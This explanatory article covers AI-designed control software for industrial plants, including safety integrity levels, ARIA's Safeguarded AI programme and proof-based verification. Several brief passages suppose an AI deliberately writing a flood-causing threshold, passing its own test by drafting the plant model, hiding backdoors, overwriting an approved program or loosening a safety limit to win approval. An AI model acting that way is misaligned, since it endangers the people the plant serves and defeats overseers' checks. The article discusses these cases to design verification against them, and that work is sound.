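# AI-designed control software for safety-critical industrial and infrastructure systems

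## How industrial control works and where AI enters

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical equipment, such as keeping a boiler at its working pressure, a pump at its speed or a reactor at its temperature. Engineers call the controlled equipment or process the plant, which in medicine includes the patient's body. A controller is software that repeatedly reads sensors on the plant and sets its valves, motors or doses. Engineers have traditionally written this software by hand. AI can now produce it for uses ranging from factory valves to insulin pumps and aircraft warning systems, either by training a neural network to choose the commands or by writing an ordinary program.

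People make three claims about AI-designed control software: that it performs well, that it is correct in a mathematical model of the plant, and that it is safe in the real plant. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, as the example of a water tank shows.

### The water tank and the closed loop

Water enters the tank through a valve and leaves it as customers draw on the supply. The level, h, is in metres. A fully open valve raises it by 0.02 m each second, and demand lowers it by anything from 0 to 0.01 m each second. The control program runs once a second, and the level must stay at or below 2.8 m. Write u for the valve opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and d for the demand during one second. The level a second later is then

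h(next) = h + 0.02u − d, with d between 0 and 0.01.

This first model assumes a perfect sensor and a valve that moves instantly.

In its 2023 guide to industrial computing security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three ways to run such equipment. In manual mode, people control the equipment entirely. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings. For example, an engineer might leave the valve a quarter open, which adds 0.005 m to the level each second, enough to balance moderate demand. If demand then stops overnight, the valve stays a quarter open and the level climbs from 2.0 m to the limit in 160 seconds.

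In a closed loop, the result of each command feeds back into the next. A sensor measures the level, the controller compares the measurement with a target value called the set point, and an actuator (here the valve) carries out the command, with no person approving each step. With a set point of 2.0 m, a very simple rule is to open the valve fully when the level is below the set point and close it otherwise. Once the level is near 2.0 m, this rule keeps it between 1.99 m and 2.02 m, whatever customers do.

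That narrow band shows that the rule performs well. The rule is also provably correct in the model. At or above 2.0 m the valve is closed, so the level cannot rise. Below 2.0 m, one second of filling adds at most 0.02 m, so a tank that starts below the limit never passes it. Both results hold only if the sensor works. If it sticks at 1.9 m, the rule holds the valve open, and with no demand the real level would rise from 2.0 m to 2.8 m in 40 seconds.

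### From the PLC to the control room

The computer that runs such a rule is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC. It repeats a fixed cycle in which it reads the inputs, runs the program on those readings, and sets the outputs. If an input changes just after the PLC reads it, the PLC doesn't detect the change until the next cycle. At the tank, where a cycle lasts a second, the water can rise 0.02 m in that time.

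PLC programs can do much more than apply a single rule like the tank's. NIST lists logic, timing, counting, arithmetic and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control among their functions. PID control is a standard method that computes each command from the current gap between measurement and set point, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. On a small installation such as an assembly line, a PLC may be the main controller, with no central server above it and little human involvement.

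Larger installations use layers of control loops. A supervisory loop calculates the set points, and local loops move the actuators to reach them, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Pipelines, railways, power grids and other systems spread over a wide area usually use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). In NIST's example, a control centre polls its remote sites at set intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed, while operators monitor the process on screens and can change the settings.

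A water company's supervisory program might raise the tank's set point to 2.4 m before the morning peak, leaving the PLC to operate the valve. This indirect control does not by itself prevent accidents, because a mistaken set point of 3.0 m would still make the tank overflow unless the PLC program rejected it.

### Separate layers of protection

Plants that can hurt people therefore have equipment whose only purpose is to stop a dangerous course of events. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. For the tank, this could be a float switch just below 2.8 m that closes a second inlet valve. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, SLAC accelerator laboratory, 2016) describes the usual wiring, in which the system trips when it loses power. In the tank example, electricity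 would hold the second valve open, so the valve would close if the cable were cut.

NIST notes that engineers historically kept safety instrumented systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control systems, so that a failure of one could not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two or let them communicate, but the safety part must still comply with the IEC 61511 safety standard.

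The case for separation rests on arithmetic that Jahanian, a safety engineer, sets out in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025). Layers of protection analysis, a method common in the process industries, starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each successive layer fails:

frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating fault × p₁ × p₂ × …

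Suppose the tank's controller gets stuck with the valve open once every ten years, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the company tolerates one overflow every 20,000 years. With only the controller and the operator, the tank would overflow once a century. The float switch must reduce that rate by a factor of 200, so it can fail no more than 0.5% of the times it is needed.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating fault. If the initiating fault is a stuck level sensor in the controller, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm will not sound when it is needed. Its factor becomes 1, and overflows occur once in 2,000 years. If the shutdown also relies on that sensor, they occur once in ten years. Where engineers cannot rule out such links, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of failures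 lead to the accident.

Identical components can fail from the same flaw, so duplicating a component doesn't necessarily add a second layer of protection. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance units running the same software. As Carrone recounts, both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because a number was too large for the 16-bit format they used. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extremes, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence.

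Some layers act only after an accident has begun. In Jahanian's example of a road tunnel fire, smoke extraction and evacuation limit the harm from the fire but do not change the chance of one starting. These are mitigation functions. The float switch is a preventive function because it keeps the overflow from happening.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade a safety function by how rarely it may fail dangerously. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4 and come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 2010 edition remains current. Voting on its replacement, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), closed in November 2026.

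The standard rates functions that act only on demand, like the float switch, by the probability of failure on each demand, and functions that work continuously by the number of dangerous failures per hour. Carrone reproduces both scales, and *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), a French paper on safety barriers, gives the same bands.

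| Level | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | The same rate as one failure in | On demand: probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

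Each band includes its lower bound and excludes its upper one. The float switch, with its permitted 0.5%, falls in SIL 2.

The failure rate permitted for an AI-designed controller depends heavily on which scale applies. If nothing stands between the controller and the accident, the controller is itself the safety function, and its failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazard that calls for SIL 3. If there is an independent shutdown system behind it, a dangerous error by the controller only places a demand on that system. IEC 61508 counts up to one demand a year as low demand, which Carrone converts to a permitted failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour for the plant and its ordinary control together. Multiplying this rate by a SIL 3 shutdown system's failure probability of under 10⁻³ again gives an accident rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though the controller can fail a thousand times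 as often.

No one can confirm the hourly failure rates for software by measuring them. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in specification or design, and Carrone points out that the statistics engineers use for worn components do not apply to such mistakes. Testing long enough to gain high confidence would be impractical. In practice, the SIL therefore sets how rigorous the development process must be, and each higher level requires more documentation, review and independent assessment. Carrone acknowledges that following the process does not guarantee the required failure rate, and that no one could prove the software had achieved it.

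### What AI adds to the plant

AI can enter this picture in three forms, which differ in what is running while the valve moves.

A learned controller is usually a neural network. In the tank example, it would read the level every second, perhaps along with the time of day and recent demand, and output a valve opening. It learns its behaviour in training, often through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward for good results. The network itself runs in the closed loop, and it has no line of code that corresponds to the 2.8 m limit.

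An AI-written program is control code that a language model produces before installation. An engineer can read it, find the line that closes a valve, and test it like any other PLC program. After installation, the language model plays no part in control, and the code produces the same outputs whenever its inputs and stored values are the same.

An AI agent can also operate equipment live, with a language model reading the plant's data and issuing set points or commands itself. There is no finished control program to examine beforehand, because the model makes each decision as it runs. If a person must approve every command, that person decides whether it takes effect. Without that approval step, the agent is the controller, even if its interface is conversational.

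Learned controllers pose another problem if they keep training after installation. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that continued learning undermines earlier verification, because a controller's behaviour in service drifts away from the behaviour engineers tested.

### Three roles in functional safety

TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. An overflow pipe that makes flooding impossible by design is a different kind of risk reduction, with higher priority. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function, so the same technology can fall into different categories.

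**AI inside a safety function.** A neural network might watch camera images of the tank and close the second valve when it detects an imminent overflow. ISO/IEC classify AI within the safety system as Usage Level A1 if it can make the function's decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, as with some diagnostic aids. AI is hardest to justify inside a safety function. Developers often choose machine learning because no scientific model of the phenomenon exists, so they have no complete model they can use to show that the function is safe. Training also favours common cases, but safety functions are needed most in rare and extreme ones. Some functional safety standards forbid AI in this role.

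**Conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.** A learned controller fills a tank, and a conventional float switch prevents overfilling. The AI can still affect safety indirectly, which puts it at Usage Level C. ISO/IEC give the example of AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. A controller that saves energy by running the tank nearly full might trip the float switch every month, which is too often for the switch to count as a low-demand function. Level D applies only where the AI is segregated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

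**AI used to develop safety functions** is Usage Level B. For example, a language model drafts the shutdown logic, engineers check it, and the installed system contains ordinary code. This level is again divided by whether the resulting function can make decisions automatically. BSI, the British standards body, describes this role in the successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as covering verification as well as design and development.

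A company could easily have one language model write both the tank's filling program and its shutdown program. Each might pass review, but if the model mistook centimetres for millimetres when reading the sensor manual, both programs could contain the same error. An engineer who multiplied their failure probabilities would then far underestimate the chance of both failing.

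## AI as designer of the controller or operator of the plant

A company can have a capable AI operate a plant's equipment live, or have it design a fixed controller that engineers check before they install it.

AI is easier to use safely as a designer than as an operator because a finished controller stays the same while people examine it. An AI operating the water tank makes 86,400 decisions a day, and people can't examine them in this way. A fixed controller is a single rule, so engineers can work out in advance what it does at every level the sensor might report. They need to determine only whether the rule meets its requirements, not whether the AI is honest or competent. This reasoning rests on four premises: people can specify the task, they can check the finished controller without trusting the AI that designed it, they install the version they checked, and they check again after every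 change.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) generalizes this idea. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the tank, the world model is the equation for the level, and the specification is the 2.8 m limit. Without the equation, engineers could prove that the valve closes at a certain reading, but not that the tank never overflows.

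The guarantee can be a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8 up, where engineers can at least calculate what share of possible situations their checks have missed.

### Specifying the task

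Control engineers routinely write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that keeping the machine within a safe region is a standard requirement for robots and drones. No comparable formula exists for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the world.

Even a narrow specification can leave something out, though, and a system that optimises hard against it is likely to exploit the gap. At peak demand, the simple rule that keeps the tank near 2.0 m opens the valve one second and closes it the next. The level stays correct, but the pressure surges might crack a pipe that the specification doesn't mention. An operator, human or AI, might hear the pipes banging and slow the valve down, while a fixed controller would keep switching it every second. The best reason to prefer a live operator is that it can respond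 to problems the specification omits.

Engineers can repair a gap in the specification once they find it, for example by adding a limit on how often a valve may move, which every later design must meet. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty of writing one isn't unique to their approach. An AI that operates the plant live without such a statement relies on its own judgement.

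A self-driving car, for example, could be required to meet a full set of requirements in specified scenarios and a smaller core of safety requirements everywhere else, with a backup system to maintain that core. This approach works well where engineers can list the dangerous states in advance, as they can for a tank, but less well for a household robot, whose surroundings and duties are much harder to list.

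### Checking without trusting the author

Suppose a water company asks a language model for a control program that stores as much water as possible, and the model writes one that opens the valve fully below 2.78 m and closes it otherwise. The proof for the 2.0 m rule also applies here. One second of filling from below 2.78 m leaves the level below 2.80 m, so the program passes. If the model had written 2.79 m instead, the level could reach almost 2.81 m and the program would fail, whether the error was accidental or a deliberate attempt to cause a flood.

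Real controllers need much longer arguments, which the AI can be required to supply by delivering each controller with a certificate, a mathematical object that a simple program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding a certificate is far harder than checking it, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. People have to trust that code, but they don't have to understand the proof or the controller.

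If the AI can't find a proof, engineers may be tempted to rely on tests, and then the AI's honesty matters again. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that an adversary can hide a backdoor in a model so that detecting it without knowing the trigger is cryptographically hard. The company could strictly refuse any controller without a certificate, but it would then turn down some safe and efficient controllers that nobody can prove safe.

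A more troublesome objection is that an AI that also drafts the specification and the plant model can pass its own test. The faulty 2.79 m program, for example, passes if the modelled valve adds only 0.01 m a second, half of what the real valve adds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan that uses AI to draft models and specifications, proposes that people audit every change to either document, much as programmers review one another's code.

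That review could become the bottleneck. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan's May 2026 successor, Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. She wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases, so that a small team can audit the work of many AI agents. She leaves open how much help people can take from AI agents, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. A proof therefore removes the need to trust the controller's designer, but someone trustworthy still has to vouch for the model and the specification.

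### Installing the controller that passed

A proof about a neural network usually concerns a mathematical function, while the plant's computer runs machine code. The software that translates the function into machine code can introduce errors, and so can rounding. A technician can also load an outdated version of the file. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they ran on.

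The water company can use ordinary engineering to check the program on the PLC, by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the approved program. Translating a neural network faithfully is harder. Dalrymple listed only as a stretch goal software that packages a network for use with high assurance that it computes exactly the function engineers verified. A regulator who took no part in the verification also needs good reason to believe that the proof belongs to this system and not another. Ammann expects that existing methods from supply-chain security and cryptography will need more work before they can provide it.

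The premise also limits what the AI may access. If the AI can write to the PLC over the company's network, it can replace the approved program at any time, so it is in effect operating the plant.

### Checking again after every change

A controller can become unsafe without anyone editing it. If the water company fits a stronger inlet pump that raises the level by 0.03 m a second, the approved 2.78 m program can fill the tank to almost 2.81 m. The controller therefore needs a new check whenever the plant or the software changes.

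People under pressure skip slow checks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a controller for a limited period, after which the plant shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the controller passes again. A missed check then stops production, which managers notice. The researchers also expect most of the cost to come at the start, because later versions can reuse the specification and the verification method. Some equipment can't simply stop (their example is a moving car), so the plant also needs a trustworthy backup controller and monitoring for signs that the world model no longer fits.

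If checks are very fast, an AI could redesign the controller every minute, which would make it hard to tell apart from an operator. The argument still applies as long as each version passes the same independent check before it reaches the valve, and people keep control of the specification and the plant model. The check is worthless if the AI can loosen the 2.8 m limit to get its new version approved.

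### ARIA's 2024 plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple, its first director, called the planned workflow a gatekeeper. AI models would help experts describe a physical system and its safety requirements. Other AI models would search for a proof that a neural network controller meets those requirements, and training would adjust the network until a proof succeeded. Only the proven network would go into service. One sample requirement is that the controller have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

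One of the work's three strands would build the modelling language and the proof checker. Another would use machine learning to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, prove limits on its probability of failure, and show that it outperformed controllers without such proofs and coped better with adverse events. This would have tested the common suspicion that controllers with such proofs can't compete with those without them.

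The applications strand would take the method into industry. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed power grids, railway signals, chemical plants, water systems and medical devices among the possible uses. It offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to gather requirements and write models by hand in a first phase. In a second phase, with just over £8 million available, two to four teams would build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator in one of these fields would be using the result in daily work. Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

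ARIA's 2024 call excluded projects that only verified software. ARIA reasoned that AI researchers already considered such work possible and valuable, and that it should instead fund work on physical systems, where those researchers were not yet convinced.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. It had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do the research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of closed funding calls, up to five teams first spent three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA stopped before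 choosing a team, so the cancellation is not evidence of how well provable controllers work.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications but let the first-phase projects finish. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than open access through a chat interface. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. This reason has little to do with control engineering.

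Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. In her thesis, she moves the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. The need is urgent because AI is making attackers more capable. Formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in the HACMS programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Proofs on that scale took a great deal of human effort, which AI may now reduce. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

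Some of this work would protect industrial plants. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that power grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires. Such a firewall could stop an intruder from sending the tank a set point of 3.0 m. It would not stop the water company's own software from sending the same set point by mistake, because the command would come from an authorised source.

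Physical control remains a later aim. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour comes with a certificate, and she lists industrial processes, medical devices and water treatment among the possible uses. But the programme ends in 2027, and she expects others to develop its most important applications after that. For now, ARIA has dropped the stage most likely to show whether the argument for AI as designer holds in a working plant.

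### AI in live operation

Companies can let an AI agent run equipment without waiting for proofs, although official advice is against letting language models make safety decisions. An agent can read maintenance notes, interpret an odd combination of readings and handle events that no specification covers. RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested some of these abilities in a simulated sawmill.

The Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen reports on a simulation in which AI agents monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the AI models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber, and no alarm went off.

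Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, blames the agents' tools as well as the models. In his view, an agent's usefulness depends on the information its tools provide, while the danger it poses depends on the actions they allow. A reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system, so an agent needs to know what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible. RISE is working on ways to attach that information to industrial data. The trial is part of OTTO, a project that runs from April 2026 to April 2029 with SEK 11.8 million from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, according to its *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

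The result is only a limited warning about live agents. Elektroniktidningen reports neither the models used nor the number of runs, so there is no failure rate, and stronger models or better data might give good results. It also reports no comparison with a fixed controller, which could easily have failed too. For example, if the tank's level sensor drifts a centimetre lower each day, a fixed controller that holds the reading at 2.0 m will let the real level rise to 2.8 m after about 80 days, while the display still shows 2.0 m.

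Engineers can account for sensor drift in a fixed controller before installing it. They might require the tank to stay below 2.8 m even when the sensor reads up to 0.1 m too low. The language model's 2.78 m program would then fail, because the real level could reach almost 2.90 m. The rule with a set point of 2.0 m would pass, with a maximum of 2.12 m. Engineers can't do this calculation for a live agent. They can simulate the drift many times and count how often the agent notices it, but they still won't know what it will do the next time.

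## Which control tasks suit an AI-designed controller

Engineers can use eight criteria to decide whether a control task suits an AI-designed controller. For the controller to be useful, the task needs a measurable goal and the controller must improve on existing control. Safety requires that the plant leave time to recover from an error and that separate equipment be able to bring the plant to a safe state. The other four criteria affect both usefulness and safety: a bounded set of actions, enough sensors, a tested plant model and limited change in the plant.

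If the existing controller already does the job as well, the other seven criteria hardly matter, so the comparison with conventional control comes first.

### Conventional control

Most plants already have PID controllers. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, a 2025 paper, reports that they are used in more than 95% of process-control loops. In a survey of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2018), 91% rated PID's impact as high and nobody rated it as low.

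With e for the error, the set point minus the measurement, the PID formula is:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Engineers tune the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. Suppose the water tank has a set point of 2.0 m, with Kp at 5 per metre and the other gains at zero. A steady demand of 0.005 m per second requires the valve to be a quarter open, and the formula gives that opening only when the level is 0.05 m too low. The level therefore settles at 1.95 m. The Ki term removes this offset because it keeps growing until the error is gone. The Kd term reacts to fast changes and can reduce overshoot.

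PID works less well where control loops disturb one another or the plant responds differently as conditions change. Both problems are common in heating and ventilation, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026).

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan ahead. At each step it computes the series of commands predicted to best meet a set objective over, say, the next hour, subject to limits such as a tank level of h ≤ 2.8 m. It carries out only the first command, then measures the result and computes again. If electricity for the inlet pump is cheaper before 6 a.m., MPC can fill the tank by then, while a PID controller holds the level at 2.0 m regardless of the price.

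IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes MPC as the most successful advanced method in the process industries, where it has been standard since the 1980s. Large economic gains usually come from optimising the set points of PID loops, which MPC can do. If a trial compares AI only with fixed settings, AI may therefore get credit for savings that MPC would also have achieved. In a two-month office trial that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues review, MPC saved about 10% compared with a fixed configuration.

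MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long when there are many on-off choices or the model is highly nonlinear (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*). A learned controller does most of its computing during training.

### When learning beats MPC

Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, devised a test that predicts, before any training, whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. They first calculate the "knowledge advantage", the average share by which MPC's cost would fall if it knew every disturbance in advance. If that share is small, understanding the plant better would help little. If it is large, they calculate "learnability", which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the model's errors depend on the plant's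 state and the latest command. Random noise, which a controller cannot learn to predict, scores near 0.

They then checked the test's predictions by training two kinds of reinforcement learning controller on five simulated cases, with five training runs of each kind.

| Simulated case | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | MPC cost | Average cost of the better learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
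| Pole balanced on a cart, noisy speed | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| The same, noise in every state variable | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| The same, friction and bumps missing from the model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 |
| Small drone close to the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

Learned controllers outperformed MPC only where MPC's model had a large and predictable error. Even there, the competing MPC's model included no disturbance, and adding friction to it might have closed the 8% gap. The reactor example shows that strong nonlinearity alone is not enough reason to prefer a neural network. Its chemistry is strongly nonlinear, but it reacts so slowly that MPC has time to correct its model's mistakes.

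The test took about nine minutes on the cart problems, compared with roughly three hours for training. It doesn't yet work for large plants, because one step exceeded the two-hour limit once a system had ten measured outputs.

### Adding learning to a PID controller

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a conventional controller. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller has to raise the machine's output from 50 to 70 and hold it there while limiting energy use and wear. It sets three commands (velocity, gain and shift), each between −1 and 1.

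The researchers trained 50 controllers with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each controller trained for 35,000 steps, the first 10,000 of them random, and was then tested once for 200 steps. For comparison, they tried 100 tunings of a PID controller with its derivative term switched off. The PID controller adjusted only velocity, with gain and shift fixed at 0.

Results varied widely between training runs of the same algorithm. With two of the algorithms, runs either succeeded or failed badly. TD3, one of the two, produced the best controller, but one of its failed controllers drove the output to 100. The best controller held gain at −1 and shift at +1. Gu and colleagues copied these two constants into the PID setup and tuned it again.

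| Controller | Total reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| PID with gain and shift at 0 | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 controller | −204.92 |
| Hybrid: PID with the two learned constants | −203.46 |

The hybrid cut the total penalty by 30%. Its tiny lead over the best TD3 controller does not show that it performs better, because each was tested only once. The hybrid also avoids the risk of installing a neural network from a failed training run, since no network remains in the control loop.

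The study does not show that finding those constants required reinforcement learning. Each constant is at one end of its range, so an engineer who tried −1, 0 and 1 for each command, with 100 PID tunings per combination, would have tested the winning pair within 900 trials. At 200 steps each, those trials would take about as much simulation as five of the 150 training runs. Gu and colleagues did not run such a search for the ordinary PID controller, and they did not test MPC. All the evidence comes from simulation. The work was funded by their employer, Liveline Technologies, which applies AI to manufacturing.

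### Goals, actions, sensors and models

The goal must be measurable because training can only improve a number. The Industrial Benchmark's original reward counted energy and wear but ignored the output target, so a controller could score well by doing as little as possible. Real plants often have several goals with no common unit. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network in Darmstadt where operators care about cost, reliable heat, efficiency, wear and emissions. Someone has to put these goals on one scale, for example by deciding how many euros to count against the controller when a production line goes cold.

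Training an AI controller on a simple goal can work better than training it on a detailed one. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained AI agents to keep a simulated power grid running. Agents rewarded only for survival lasted an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for agents whose reward combined several objectives.

Limiting a controller's actions makes training easier and helps safety, because engineers can examine the worst command it could give. The Darmstadt controller chooses among three options for each of four pieces of equipment, so it has only 81 possible commands. But tight limits can rule out the best solution, and Zetto and colleagues' agents learned faster and more steadily with 203 permitted actions than with 82.

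The sensors must distinguish situations that call for different commands. Three thermometers in a Darmstadt storage tank can't show exactly how much heat the tank holds, because the water forms layers of different temperatures. But extra data can slow learning. The grid agents learned fastest when they received only the load on each line.

Engineers usually use a plant model both to train a controller and to check it. Lademann and colleagues describe a model that predicted two days of electricity totals to within 6% and gas totals to within 5%. Several of its fitted values were at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests remaining errors in the model or the measurements. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that train on plant records without a simulator, including one for keeping rolled steel flat. Checking the resulting controller from records alone is hard because most industrial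 controllers always give the same command in the same situation, so the records don't show what a different command would have done.

When a plant changes, a controller's earlier training and checks become less relevant. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that AI models can lose accuracy when production processes change. At a plant like Darmstadt's, a new boiler or electricity tariff may require revising the simulation and retraining the controller. The agencies add that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, so a small gain may not justify the upkeep.

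### Time to recover and a safe state

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time as the interval between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if no safety function acted. For a tank filled to 2.0 m with its valve stuck open and no demand, this interval is 40 seconds. InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, counts from the moment the safety function trips, which leaves 5 seconds if a float switch trips at 2.7 m. A common rule of thumb allows the safety function half the available time, so the second valve would have to close within 2.5 seconds.

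A plant also needs a safe state that it can be put into. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep working to keep the plant safe. Closing the tank's inlet is passive and prevents an overflow, but if a hospital depends on the water, the inlet can't stay closed for long.

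Independent protection matters because HSE accepts no claimed rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, for a control system not developed as safety-related. A company that can't accept an overflow every 11 years needs separate protection, whether a person or an AI designed the controller.

### Set points, actuators and emergency shutdown

The same learning algorithm can do very different jobs at the tank. For example, it could choose a new set point between 1.5 m and 2.4 m every 15 minutes, which the PLC would follow with the same on-off rule as before. Whatever set point the algorithm chose, the level would stay at or below 2.42 m. Engineers can prove this from the PLC rule without examining the neural network.

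The Darmstadt controller works at this level. Every three minutes it decides which equipment runs and at what settings, while the PLC continues to handle pumps, valves and temperature control. If the storage temperature leaves its permitted range, the old rule-based controller takes over. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that companies can introduce set-point control in stages, starting with monitoring, then suggestions to staff, and finally automatic changes.

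If the algorithm moves the valve itself, no PLC rule corrects its mistakes, and 40 seconds of bad commands can flood the site. Training with a safety limit does not remove this risk because, as Bloor and colleagues explain, standard constrained reinforcement learning limits violations only on average. If the limit allows the tank an average of 0.1 seconds a day above 2.8 m, a controller that lets it overflow for 100 seconds once every 1,000 days satisfies the limit. Direct control therefore needs either a proof covering the network or a separate layer that blocks dangerous commands.

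Emergency shutdown suits the algorithm least. If the float switch has to act once in ten years and the algorithm decides every second, only one decision in about 315 million matters. Engineers can simulate more emergencies, but only those they have thought of. The correct response at the trip level is always to close the valve, so there is also nothing to optimise. HSE advises engineers to prefer simple technology for such measures. A learned detector might still be worth considering where no simple sensor can detect the danger.

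### The criteria applied to seven tasks

The ratings below are broad judgements about the usual form of each task, and individual plants will differ.

| Criterion | Gas treatment | Steel rolling | Fusion plasma | Grid switching | Emergency shutdown | Insulin dosing | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal (usefulness) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Gain over existing control (usefulness) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
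| Bounded actions (both) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough sensors (both) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Tested plant model (both) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Limited change (both) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Time to recover (safety) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Independent safe state (safety) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
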